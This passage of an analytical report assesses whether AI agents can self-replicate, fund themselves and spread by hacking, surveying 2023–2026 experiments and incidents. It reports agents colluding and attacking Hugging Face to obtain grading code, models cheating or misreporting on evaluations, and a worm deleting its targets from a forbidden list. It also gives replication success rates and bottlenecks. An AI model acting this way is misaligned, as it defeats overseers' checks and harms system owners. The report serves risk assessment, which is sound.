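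The evidence on money is worse for the project, because Wen's interview suggests that agents supposed to need no human depended on his personal credit. He said that he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, that the agents used them up within minutes, and that he had maxed out his credit cards to keep them running. If even two thousand agents were sharing a payment, each got fifty cents. He was vague about which automatons were making a profit, and said that an agent with a winning strategy would not advertise it, any more than a human trader would. That is a reasonable explanation, but it means that nobody can check whether any of them were profitable.

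### OpenLife and EternalSeedBox (2026)

Two research projects from 2026 are better documented. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) report on six agents that they ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks, up to mid-June. They gave the agents no task except to continue existing. Each agent had a monthly budget that its thinking used up, and an agent that ran out counted as dead.

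The team built OpenLife on OpenClaw, the agent framework described earlier. OpenClaw's standard files define the agent as an assistant, discourage it from trying to preserve itself, and keep it quiet unless someone speaks to it. Masumori and colleagues first had to delete or reverse all of these instructions. They did so by editing text, so a developer's restraints are evidently no harder to remove from a harness than from open weights.

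The agents adapted to having little money. The first one, sami, initially woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep, until the researchers lengthened the interval. When mass posting got little response, and one reader dismissed it as "slop", the agents tried writing less and building relationships. One cluster of sami's memories is labeled "Monetization Dead Ends", but Masumori and colleagues report that the agents did earn their first outside income. They also say that they created accounts for the agents, repaired failures and made changes the agents requested, because an agent can't yet obtain an identity or a wallet on its own. The experiment did not involve agents launching copies of themselves, and it was still running when they wrote.

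EternalSeedBox, a file-sharing system from September 2026, copies itself very well but contains no language model, so it isn't an agent in the sense used here. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes a design in which each server holds bitcoin and decides every twelve hours whether to renew its lease, pay for a new server, or send its money to a healthier server descended from the same original before its own lease expires. A person only has to start the first server.

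Dogariu and Pouwelse tested the real code against simulated versions of the bitcoin network and the server market. Given €10,000 and no income, the population reached 33 and had died out by day 153. With a generous simulated income, it had 268 births and 190 deaths in 510 simulated days and was still alive at the end. Ordinary software can therefore buy a server and install a copy of itself there, as long as someone will sell it one. It would need a language model for less predictable tasks, such as finding customers or responding to a closed account. Every server in the tested system checks for new code once a minute and installs whatever it finds, so whoever controls the code could shut down the entire population with one update.

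### How the cases score

The table leaves out EternalSeedBox, which has no language model and reproduced in a simulation.

| Case | Deliberate launch | Working copies | Self-funding | Survived an attempt to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosGPT | Yes | No | No | No known attempt |
| Truth Terminal | Yes | No | Partly: gifts and a memecoin | No known attempt |
| tee_hee_he | Yes | No | Not shown | No known attempt; developers locked out of its accounts for a time |
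| Spore.fun | Yes | Yes, 13 offspring | Yes, from speculators | No known attempt; developers held a kill switch |
| Automaton | Yes | Designed to, not shown | Not shown; founder paid | No known attempt |
| OpenLife | Yes, with human help | No | Partly: some first income | No known attempt |

All six pass the first test, though OpenLife's researchers stayed closely involved. Only Spore.fun clearly passes the second. It also passes the third if money from speculators counts. Truth Terminal and OpenLife partly pass the third. No case passes the fourth, because no launcher is known to have tried to stop an agent and failed.

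*Self-Sovereign Agent* sets out four levels of independence: an agent first depends on a sponsor, then supports itself, then replicates, and finally adapts to what its opponents do. The projects have developed in a different order. Automaton's makers built the machinery for replication while the agents apparently still depended on sponsors. Copying was relatively easy to program, and an enthusiastic sponsor can pay for it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes the existing attempts as economically limited, since most rely on memecoins and would suffer badly if a platform changed its rules.

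Apart from the anonymous maker of ChaosGPT, these launchers were artists, entrepreneurs and researchers working under their own names. The last column is empty because they wanted to watch their agents, repair them or profit from them, which requires some control. *Self-Sovereign Agent* expects profit-seeking developers to begin with agents that share a wallet with them or pay them a kind of tax. A developer who shares a wallet can cut off the agent's funds by emptying it. Someone who wanted an agent to keep running beyond anyone's control would have good reason not to publish a paper about it, so the public cases are a biased sample. They show what people have done openly, but they can't rule out a quiet release by someone else.

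### The attack on Hugging Face

In the most alarming real incident of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, in July while taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. Nobody had released them. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

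OpenAI said agents also broke into its own systems, and it called the break-in a "warning shot". In the company's account, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November, five agents used the work of others on 19 July to run commands on its research computers, change the evaluation's settings and retrieve private grading code.

This incident fails the first test, since OpenAI launched the agents to measure them and nobody meant them to attack anyone. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Even if a court agrees, the finding would be negligence, not deliberate release. The incident is also poor evidence about whether agents can copy or fund themselves, because OpenAI had started all the hundreds of agents for its evaluation and was paying for their computing.

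The OpenAI case is much better evidence of what a group of agents might do after release. No agents in the deliberate launches above organised a joint attack on a well-known company. Spore.fun's agents had every encouragement to be ruthless, but they mostly posted on social media. The models at OpenAI were far more capable, and they cooperated on a large scale without anyone telling them to. Someone who released models that capable might not need to plan their cooperation in advance.

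### Is there an AI worm in the wild?

Criminals are using AI agents. On 24 November 2026 the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using them. According to CyberScoop, the attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones. The Centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

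In these attacks, people use the agents as tools, as most criminals probably would. But the same people now have open models, working harnesses and practice using both, so a criminal who decided to release an agent would have less to learn than a year ago. The Centre's report is evidence that the models and harnesses needed for a release are spreading, but not that anyone has used them for one.

As of the start of December 2026, no public evidence confirms that a worm running on a language model has spread by itself outside a laboratory. Some headlines could give the opposite impression. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) is about a researchers' prototype. *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (Red Code, 2026) notes that Zhou and Freeman's October study of small models did not demonstrate an autonomous AI worm in the wild.

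The lack of a confirmed case is good evidence that no aggressive agent has spread widely. A worm that spread as fast as WannaCry would be hard to miss, and investigators would probably find the model or its traffic within days. But a single files-only agent that rents a server, pays its bills and bothers nobody would look much like any other customer's software. A few of these could already exist without any public record of them.

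## Can AI models copy themselves when they have access to a machine?

Several open-weight models can copy themselves onto a computer that someone has already let them use. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai showed this in 2024 with models well behind the best of the time. It is much less certain that an agent could gain access to a computer on its own and keep that access after copying itself.

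In the tests described here, the agent has permission to use the target machine, whereas the agents of Air and colleagues had to break in. In most of the tests, the agent is also told to copy itself. Some researchers instead study unprompted copying, as *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did with 21 models, but a deliberate release doesn't require that.

### The agents of 2023

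For their 2023 study of ARA, Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, three from versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one from Anthropic's Claude, and gave each the same 12 tasks. The easiest task was to find a password in a computer's files, and one of the hardest was to retrain an open model to handle longer texts. Several tasks of intermediate difficulty were things a self-replicating agent might have to do, such as setting up a bitcoin wallet, installing an open model called GPT-J on a rented server, writing a new agent, and making sure that the agent starts again if its computer restarts.

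The four agents completed nine of the 48 runs and partly completed three more. All four found the password, two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up a fact on Wikipedia, and one listed the BBC's most-read articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included every task that involved installing or maintaining an agent. In the best attempt at installing GPT-J, the agent got as far as renting a large server and downloading some relevant code. Another agent rented a server but didn't save the key it needed to log in.

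Many of the failures were odd by human standards. One agent was supposed to count the dogs in a picture, decided to train its own image-recognition model, and made up a dataset to train it on. Another created a bitcoin wallet and then got stuck in a loop looking for the wallet's credentials. The agents were especially bad at tasks that involved their own software. The Claude agent wrote a script to restart its harness, tested the script by stopping the harness, and would have ended its own run if the real harness had been on that machine. (The researchers had put a dummy there.)

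Kinniment and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that were easier than replicating in the wild. An agent that can't install a model on a rented server, with the account already paid for, is not going to sustain itself on the internet, so the failures were good evidence that the agents of 2023 posed no danger of this kind. Success would have been much weaker evidence of danger. Kinniment and colleagues warned that the result might not last, because better harnesses, further training or larger models could each produce more capable agents. There was already a hint of this in their results, where the released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than an earlier version, although OpenAI's extra training had aimed to make it helpful and harmless, not better at replicating.

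### Two studies at Fudan University

By the end of 2024, some agents could carry out every step of copying themselves. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two models with about 70 billion parameters each, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. They used open-weight models because they wanted the agents to make full copies of themselves, including the weights.

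Each agent ran on an isolated computer with enough GPUs to run two copies at once. Its weights and code were in one folder, and the researchers told it to make a running copy of itself on the same computer. A trial counted as a success if, at the end, a second agent was running that could do everything the first could and could keep running without it. The agent had to copy the folder, start one program to run the model and another to run the harness, and get the two programs to work together, which sometimes took more than 30 steps. The researchers did not help during a trial.

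Qwen copied itself in nine trials out of ten and Llama in five. Neither model ever refused. In three of its trials, Llama failed to identify the components of an agent like itself. For example, it did not give the copy a running model, or it started a dummy server and treated that as the copy's model. In another failed trial, an agent suspected that two programs were in conflict and shut down the one running its own model.

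Pan and colleagues also told the agents to pass the instruction on, so that each copy would copy itself. Both models succeeded at least once. If its copies couldn't do this, a released agent would have to make every copy itself.

The same team published a larger study in March 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. It tested 32 open-weight models, from under 2 billion to 123 billion parameters, in ten trials each. This time the agent started in one *container*, a sealed-off software environment that behaves much like a separate computer, and had to copy itself into another. The researchers gave it credentials for a login service modelled on Google's cloud. After logging in, it received a new container with a GPU, where it had to transfer its files, install the missing software, and start the model and the harness. The researchers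 had deliberately left some necessary software off the installation list. They counted a trial as a success if the model and harness were both running in the new container and the copy replied to a greeting. Models with more than 30 billion parameters had two hours, and smaller ones had 40 minutes.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* reports that 11 of the 32 systems copied themselves at least once, though its later analysis gives the number as nine. Two of them, built on models from Mistral and Alibaba, succeeded in 70 per cent of trials. The most surprising success was Qwen2.5 14B, a model with about 14 billion parameters that can run on a mid-range PC, which copied itself in 30 per cent of trials. Systems with higher scores on LiveBench, a broad test of language models, tended to be more successful (the correlation was 0.69), and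 none that scored below about 39 ever succeeded.

Ten trials per system give only a rough estimate of its success rate. Llama's five successes in the 2024 study are compatible with a true success rate between about 19 and 81 per cent. A system with a true rate of 10 per cent would fail all ten trials about 35 per cent of the time, so some of the 21 systems that never succeeded may also have been able to copy themselves.

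The team also tested one model, Qwen2.5 72B, under harder conditions. The agent deleted existing files when the new container was short of disk space, and it shut down other services that were using network connections it needed. The study gives these as examples and doesn't report how often the agent succeeded, but they suggest that a copying agent could damage a machine without being told to.

### How much did the harness help?

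These results seemed to contradict those of much larger companies. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4o scored zero in 100 trials of ARA tasks, and concluded that o1 and o3-mini could do only a few of the steps that replication requires. Google DeepMind had concluded the same about Gemini 1.0. Yet on public leaderboards, Gemini 1.0 and o1 ranked above the two models in the 2024 study.

Pan and colleagues changed the usual harness in two ways. The model had to plan three steps ahead before each action. It also had to divide its reasoning into parts, such as describing the situation, naming what was still missing and noting what it had learned so far. In their 2025 study, they suggest that the companies' tests did not bring out everything the models could do, but they couldn't settle the question because the companies had not published enough detail about their harnesses.

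A good harness improves a model's results. In cyber tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks improving the harness of a leading model and raised its success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. With the best harness, the model also reached a 25 per cent success rate while producing only about 13 per cent as much text. These gains are useful, but they are much smaller than the difference between a model that always fails and one that succeeds nine times out of ten.

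The tasks probably explain more. OpenAI's tests included creating a bitcoin wallet, and DeepMind's included starting a server at a real cloud company. Both companies had their agents install a different model, Mistral 7B. At Fudan, the agents' instructions included the credentials they needed, and in the 2025 study the folder they had to copy already contained scripts for starting the model and the harness. The agents still had to find those scripts and work out how to use them, but they didn't have to write them.

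### A routine task

Critics of the Fudan studies argue that the agents did little more than type commands to copy files, start programs and check for errors, all of which language models do well. The details largely support them. In about 90 per cent of cases in the 2025 study, the agent moved the whole folder with a single command. The researchers' instructions for copying the system by hand have only five steps, and a programmer could turn those into a script that would work almost every time. Both containers were on the same physical server, although Pan and colleagues report that their first experiments in 2024 used two machines on a local network, with compressed versions of the models.

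The studies also left out much of what ARA requires. The agents did not have to earn money, find a company willing to rent them a computer, or improve themselves. Self-replication under these conditions is one of the easier barriers to runaway AI, although the title of the 2024 paper makes it sound like the last one by calling it a "red line".

The agents did complete the whole process, though, including starting the copy and getting a response from it. They used models small enough to run on hardware that many people own, and they often recovered from errors. Some dealt with missing packages and full disks, either of which could have stopped an ordinary script.

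It isn't reassuring that the task is routine when the release is deliberate, because a releaser can prepare a tidy folder, include the scripts and supply the first login, as the Fudan researchers did. Training models to refuse wouldn't help much either. Moving a folder to another server and starting the programs in it is a normal request, and a model that always refused it would be useless for a lot of honest work.

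The agent also doesn't need any deep knowledge of itself. A language model can't normally read its own weights, but *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that an agent can make a perfect copy of the file that holds them. In that paper's experiments, very small models try something much harder, which is to write the code and training material for their own successors. An agent that can copy its file doesn't need to do this.

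### RepliBench

To design RepliBench, published in spring 2025, the AI Security Institute started from the outcome of an AI system replicating across the internet and worked backwards to the abilities this would require. This method is a version of fault tree analysis, which engineers use to trace an accident to its possible causes. The Institute arrived at four areas and 20 *task families*, or groups of related tasks. Its announcement gives the number of tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another.

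| Area | Example of a task | Results in spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Open an account with a cloud company | Strong on cloud websites and cryptocurrency payments; failed the identity check |
| Obtaining weights | Move a model's weights to another server despite security measures | Struggled against the more realistic defences |
| Copying onto new machines | Deploy copies across a network, and see whether a copy can do the same | Struggled |
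| Persisting | Build a system for controlling a network of machines | Struggled |

The tests ran in a sealed-off environment with simulated versions of outside services where possible. Of the seven models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. It scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine when only the hardest versions of the tasks counted.

Those scores measure the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, which researchers call pass@10. If the attempts are independent, that chance exceeds 50 per cent when each attempt has more than a 6.7 per cent chance of success. So a model could score above 50 per cent on a task that it fails more than nine times out of ten. Whether it is reasonable to allow ten attempts depends on the task. An agent that makes a mistake while installing software can usually start again, but an agent that makes a suspicious application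 to a cloud company may lose the account and perhaps its money.

The test scores could also understate the models' abilities. The AI Security Institute saw models stop early, hand in incomplete work, or report finishing a task when they had done nothing. Some refused to continue after noticing that they were in a simulation, and others skipped steps that seemed unethical. A low score caused by refusal is less reassuring than one caused by inability, because further training can remove refusals.

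Fudan's results show that a model with 14 billion parameters could already have copied itself in 2024, yet RepliBench found that some of the best models in the world were struggling to do so in 2025. The difference is mostly in what the tests required. The Fudan agents had scripts to start from, and the copy needed to answer only one greeting. In RepliBench, the AI Security Institute found that models had trouble setting up robust, lasting deployments from scratch, which is much harder than making a copy that works briefly.

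### Why passing the parts does not show the whole

The AI Security Institute claims that a model probably needs to be able to do all of these tasks to replicate on its own, but it doesn't claim that a model which can do them all would succeed.

One reason is that an agent must succeed in all four areas, and the probabilities multiply. If replication takes one success in each area, and an agent has an independent 60 per cent chance of each, its chance of succeeding in all four is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13 per cent. With a 90 per cent chance in each area, the overall chance is still only about 66 per cent. Each area also involves many separate steps, so replication actually takes more than four successes.

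An agent that can start again is much more likely to succeed. With a 13 per cent chance of getting through the chain on each attempt, it would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 75 per cent of the time. This is another reason why the consequences of failure matter so much. A mediocre agent will eventually succeed if it can keep failing without consequence, and a releaser could also start several agents at once. But if every failure uses up money or alerts someone, only the first few attempts count.

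Testing each step separately also removes the difficulty of moving from one step to the next. Researchers start every test with the right files in the right place. In a real attempt, the agent starts each step with whatever it left behind in the last one, including mistakes it hasn't noticed. Zhou and Freeman saw this effect in 2026 in small models, which could do many individual steps but not the whole sequence.

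RepliBench also doesn't include anyone working against the model. A real agent would have to complete every step while hosting companies, banks and the owners of other machines looked for unusual activity. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could successfully replicate.

A model's failure at some of the steps in self-replication is less reassuring when a person deliberately releases it, because that person can supply the weights and open the first account. The releaser can't do the copying for every later copy or keep each one running, so the abilities to watch are copying onto new machines and persisting on them. Models in 2025 were weak at both.

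### From 5 to 60 per cent

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives the success rates of successive models on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model of early 2023 scored less than 5 per cent. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60 per cent.

This is a large rise in about two and a half years, and it fits the other evidence. In 2023 Kinniment and colleagues' agents couldn't install GPT-J, but by the end of 2024 models could install themselves, though they were much smaller than GPT-4 was believed to be. However, an average over 11 evaluations can rise a lot even if scores on the hardest ones barely change. A model could reach 60 per cent by doing fairly well on everything, or by doing almost perfectly on the easy tasks and failing the rest, in which case it would have no chance of completing the chain. AISI's results from the third quarter of 2025 look more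 like the second case. The five best models did well at obtaining computing power and money but struggled to copy themselves onto machines and stay there. AISI concluded that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

A straight line through the two scores would reach about 90 per cent by the end of 2026, but this is only an extrapolation. AISI did not announce a new RepliBench score in its blog posts from January to the end of October 2026. The most recent public measurement is therefore more than a year old, and AI models have improved a great deal since then.

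In summer 2026 AISI reported that standard tests limit how much computing an agent may use, and that raising the limit changes both the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. Earlier scores may therefore understate what an agent could do if its releaser let it run for weeks. But in July AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and undetected cheating can make scores too high.

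AISI also estimated in July that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap for replication is similar, open-weight models reached the 60 per cent level by about the middle of 2026. Their performance matters more for a deliberate release than the best closed model's record, because a releaser who wants full copies has to use publicly available weights.

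### What companies and researchers reported in 2026

AI companies publish a *system card* with each major model, describing the tests they ran before release. Recent cards no longer feature replication prominently. The risk assessment summarised in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, covers chemical and biological weapons, AI research and development, and misalignment, with a separate set of cyber tests. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 has three threat categories: biological, cyber and AI self-improvement.

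Neither list has a category for self-replication, which OpenAI and Anthropic had previously placed among the most serious risks. Both companies may test parts of it under other headings, since an agent that is very good at hacking and software engineering has most of the skills needed to replicate. But strong scores on cyber tests or on the early stages of RepliBench don't show whether an agent can keep a copy of itself running for a month.

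The best recent evidence comes from tests of the whole process, such as Zhou and Freeman's tests of GLM-5.2 and other models. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), their simplified tests left out some security steps. So their result, like the Fudan results, mainly shows what happens once an agent has access to a machine.

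Zhou and Freeman found that a model with 9 billion parameters got inference running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Every agent in the 2023 study failed to get a model running on an unfamiliar machine, and the agents at Fudan had scripts to help them do it. A small model that can usually do this could copy itself to a much wider range of machines, provided it can get access to them.

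## Can they spread to machines they have to break into?

In laboratory tests, agents have broken into computers, copied themselves there and then attacked the next one. But the researchers had planted the weaknesses the agents exploited, and nobody was defending the machines. Most of the public evidence comes from three experiments in 2026. In May, Air and colleagues had agents break into servers and install a complete model. In June, Guan and colleagues reported on a worm that devised its own attacks on a simulated company network. In October, Zhou and Freeman tested whether agents could spread across cheap household devices, but they left the devices unlocked.

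### Breaking in and moving in

At Fudan, the agents already had a login for the machine they copied themselves to. In ordinary hacking tests, the agent breaks in but has nothing to install. Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested breaking in and self-copying together. They gave their agent the address of a server running a small web application. The agent had to find the application's weakness, use it to get login details, take full control of the server, and set up a working model and harness there. A run counted as a success if the newly installed model answered requests.

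Air and colleagues carried out more than 1,000 runs with 22 versions of the agent's instructions. In most runs, the attacking machine and the target were two containers on the same physical server. The instructions gave the agent its goal and the target's address but not the target's weakness, and nobody helped the agent after the run started.

The open-weight models installed copies of themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 couldn't copy themselves because their weights stay on company servers, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. Their successes are not self-replication. Air and colleagues included Claude and GPT to estimate what open-weight models will be able to do once they catch up.

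Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent. Among the models that copied themselves, Qwen3.6-27B did best, also with 33 per cent. The much larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19 per cent.

All these figures exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and if those count as failures, its success rate falls to 15 per cent. Qwen3.6-27B refused in 11 of 59, which would lower its rate to 27 per cent. Excluding refusals makes sense for an open-weight model, because a releaser can train them away. The lower figure is more relevant to someone who has to use GPT-5.4 through OpenAI.

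The samples are also fairly small, so Qwen3.6-27B's true success rate could plausibly be from 22 to 48 per cent, and GPT-5.4's from 20 to 50 per cent. The two models used different harnesses, so their identical scores don't show that they are equally capable.

### Where the runs failed

Air and colleagues recorded how far each run got. The table gives the number of runs that reached each stage, leaving out refusals.

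| Model | Runs | Took full control | Weights on target | Model started | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 45 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 77 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 34 | 29 | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
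| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The Claude and GPT models usually managed to break in but much less often produced a working copy. Together they took control of the target in 264 of 277 runs and produced a working copy in only 49. GPT-5 broke in 45 times but never got the model running afterwards.

The Claude models improved quickly at the later stages. Opus 4, released in May 2025, usually failed to get the weights onto the target. Six months later, Opus 4.5 usually managed that but couldn't get the installed model to answer. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, largely overcame both problems, and the success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months.

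Qwen3.6-27B failed to obtain login details in 20 of its 48 runs, and in another 11 it transferred the weights but couldn't start the model. In the open-weight runs, one agent broke in and then launched a second agent to do the copying, because a single agent would have run out of room to keep track of its work. With the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the second agent never started in half of the successful break-ins.

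Failures that happen after the second agent has started are probably easy to reduce. Air and colleagues usually traced them to a lack of working memory or a file transfer that took too long. They used general-purpose harnesses and did not train any model for the task. A patient releaser could build a specialized harness and train a model, and would then probably succeed against these same targets more often than the published rates suggest.

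These figures are surely too high for real targets. Each application had a single, simple weakness, and no firewall or intrusion detection protected it. Air and colleagues also point out that real web applications, unlike these, rarely expose login details for the whole machine, so an attacker would usually need further steps. OpenAI's agents have since broken into a real company, Hugging Face, which makes it harder to argue that agents can only hack practice targets. But those agents ran on models whose weights a releaser can't download, so the incident is weak evidence of what a worm built on Qwen could do.

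Experts in Live Science's report also objected that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would look very suspicious. This is a good objection to a worm that copies a 119-gigabyte model onto every machine it infects. It is weaker for smaller models, and it hardly applies to machines that use a model running elsewhere, as most of those in the Toronto experiment did. Large transfers are also less conspicuous where people work with AI every day, and those places have the most GPUs.

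### From one copy to a chain

A worm needs its copies to make copies. Air and colleagues first tested this by saving the state of a machine after a successful run, and then starting many new runs from that saved copy against a target with a different weakness. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's success rate was 19 per cent on the first hop, 9 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third. If each copy had only one attempt, the chance of getting through all three hops would be

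0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand.

The rates fell even though the agents took control of the target more often on later hops, in 94 per cent of runs on the second and 96 per cent on the third, compared with 64 per cent on the first. The runs failed after that, while the agent was copying the weights and starting the model.

Refusals were a bigger problem. The model refused in none of the 114 runs on the second hop, but in 327 of the 421 on the third. Air and colleagues think the name of the third target, which appeared in the instructions, triggered the refusals. A chain could therefore end for arbitrary reasons after its releaser has gone, unless someone has first trained the model not to refuse.

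The best-known result comes from a separate demonstration on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B once, on the Canadian machine, with one set of instructions. It broke into the other three in turn, using a different weakness each time, and installed its weights, its harness and the original instructions on each. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, a little under an hour per new machine. The last copy was working and could have continued, but the researchers stopped the experiment.

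This is the clearest demonstration so far that a public model can spread by breaking into machines and carry everything it needs with it, but it doesn't show how often such a chain would succeed. If Qwen3.6-27B had its usual one-in-three chance on each hop, it would complete three hops in a row on the first try only about 4 per cent of the time. The researchers had also rented a suitable GPU machine for every hop and arranged for each copy to find the next target at the same address, so no copy had to search for one.

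A copy could try many targets. If it attacks *n* suitable machines before somebody shuts it down, and succeeds against a share *s* of them, it leaves *s* × *n* new copies on average. The population grows when that number is above one. With a success rate of 33 per cent, four attacks are enough, and with 6 per cent, it takes seventeen. A mediocre success rate therefore gives little protection if suitable machines are plentiful, but it matters a great deal if they are rare.

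### A worm that plans its own attacks

Guan and colleagues tested their agent on a much more varied set of machines. They wanted to find out whether a worm driven by a model small enough to run on one GPU could spread through a network it had no prior information about. Their test network imitated a company's, with 33 virtual machines that included Linux servers, Windows systems and small devices such as cameras and sensors. Each machine had at least one weakness of a kind that attackers exploit in practice, either a published software flaw or a careless setting, such as a default password.

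In each of 15 runs, the researchers started one agent on one machine and left it alone for seven days. On average, the worm correctly identified weaknesses on 31.3 machines, took control of 23.1 and installed a working copy of the agent on 20.4, or 61.8 per cent of the network. The copies made further copies, reaching about five generations on average and seven in two of the runs.

Most individual attacks failed. Across all the runs there were 954 attempts:

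- in 785, the agent identified the right weakness;
- in 346, it went on to take control of the machine;
- in 306, it also started a new copy there.

The counts in the paper give an overall success rate of 32 per cent, although the newsletter Import AI (2026) reports about 37 per cent. The most common failure, in 288 attempts, was that the agent chose a sensible attack but made a mistake in carrying it out, such as writing faulty code.

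The worm still spread because its copies repeated failed attacks. If every attempt had an independent 32 per cent chance of success, the worm would break into a machine within five attempts about 85 per cent of the time. Real machines differ in how hard they are to break into, and the worm failed to get into some of them all week. But a model that fails at most of its attempts can still take over most of a network if nobody responds to the failed ones.

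The worm was slow, though. It had to query its model hundreds of times for each target and took about five days to reach half the machines, whereas SQL Slammer and other old worms spread as fast as the network allowed. The number of infected machines also grew roughly linearly at first, whereas it would have grown exponentially if every copy had reproduced at a steady rate. One likely reason is that the copies shared a fixed amount of computing power, so each new copy left less for the others.

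### Whose computers ran the model?

Guan and colleagues designed the worm to run its model on the GPUs it captures, and their abstract describes the threat as "self-sustaining". In the 15 main runs, however, the model ran on a fixed pool of 30 GPUs that the researchers provided from outside the test network, because they had too few to put real ones into every copy of the network. Those runs therefore did not show whether the worm can sustain itself on captured GPUs.

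In a separate test, Guan and colleagues gave the agent full access to machines with GPUs and asked it to install its model, start it, and launch a copy of the agent that used it. The agent succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8 per cent), compared with 30 of 32 when it only had to launch a copy that relied on the existing pool. Installing a model is evidently harder than installing an agent, as Air and colleagues also found. Guan and colleagues did not test breaking in and installing the model together. In Air and colleagues' four-machine chain, each copy did run on the GPU of the machine it had just broken into, but every target was a GPU server with a simple weakness. It is still unclear how well a worm would do on a mixed network with only the GPUs it had captured.

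### How much of the worm was the researchers' work?

Someone releasing the worm deliberately would also need its harness, which took serious engineering to build. The harness split the attack into eight phases, each with its own instructions and tools. It also kept an organised record of what the agent had tried, forced the agent to drop attacks that weren't working, and looked up relevant guidance in a library. The agent kept making errors when installing itself on new machines until the researchers wrote special tools for copying. With those tools, it launched a copy on 88 per cent of the machines it had taken over.

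Guan and colleagues conclude that the harness limits such agents more than the model does. An unaltered public model from 2025 was good enough, but the person in the opening scenario, with a downloaded model and a page of instructions, would be unlikely to get these results. The researchers have withheld their harness. However, a harness is only software, so this protection could disappear quickly if a capable person publishes one for others to use.

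The library also helped the worm use new flaws. Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The researchers added public information about them to the library, and the agent succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. This is an advance, because conventional worms can't do it. But people chose those documents, and after a release the agent would have to find and select new ones itself, or its knowledge would slowly go out of date.

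The agent also sometimes changed its own software. The researchers had put a list of forbidden machines in its code, and several times the agent found the list and removed its target from it without being prompted to. The researchers had expected that an agent with full control of a machine could disable any safeguard on it, so they contained the worm with barriers that ran outside the machines it could reach, and these held. If a releaser tells an agent to leave hospitals alone and relies on a list in its files to enforce this, the hospitals may have very little protection.

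### A network with no defenders

The Toronto network was about as easy for a worm to spread through as a network can be. Every machine had a usable weakness and could reach every other machine. None had antivirus software or an active firewall, and nobody was monitoring the network. On a real network, many machines would have no usable weakness, and the agent might spend hours of slow reasoning on each before giving up.

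*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the experiment better evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can operate unnoticed. It adds that ordinary measures would still block the worm's routes. These include installing updates, cancelling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and dividing a network into separate parts. The researchers deliberately didn't teach the worm to hide, so the experiment can't show how well it would hide if it tried.

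David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who was not directly involved, told Scientific American that the work was a "wake-up call" to develop countermeasures sooner. That seems fair. The worm is a good reason to fix well-known weaknesses quickly, but the results are much weaker evidence about networks where people already do.

Air and colleagues tested agents on four small applications written for the study, which left open whether agents could handle anything more realistic. The Toronto experiment partly answers that objection, because many of the weaknesses it used came from real software and some had featured in major attacks. In both experiments, though, researchers made sure that the targets had weaknesses to find.

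### Fifteen TV boxes

Both experiments depended on powerful GPUs. Zhou and Freeman studied whether a replicator could work without them. They ran several separate tests, and much of the argument about their work comes from treating them as a single test.

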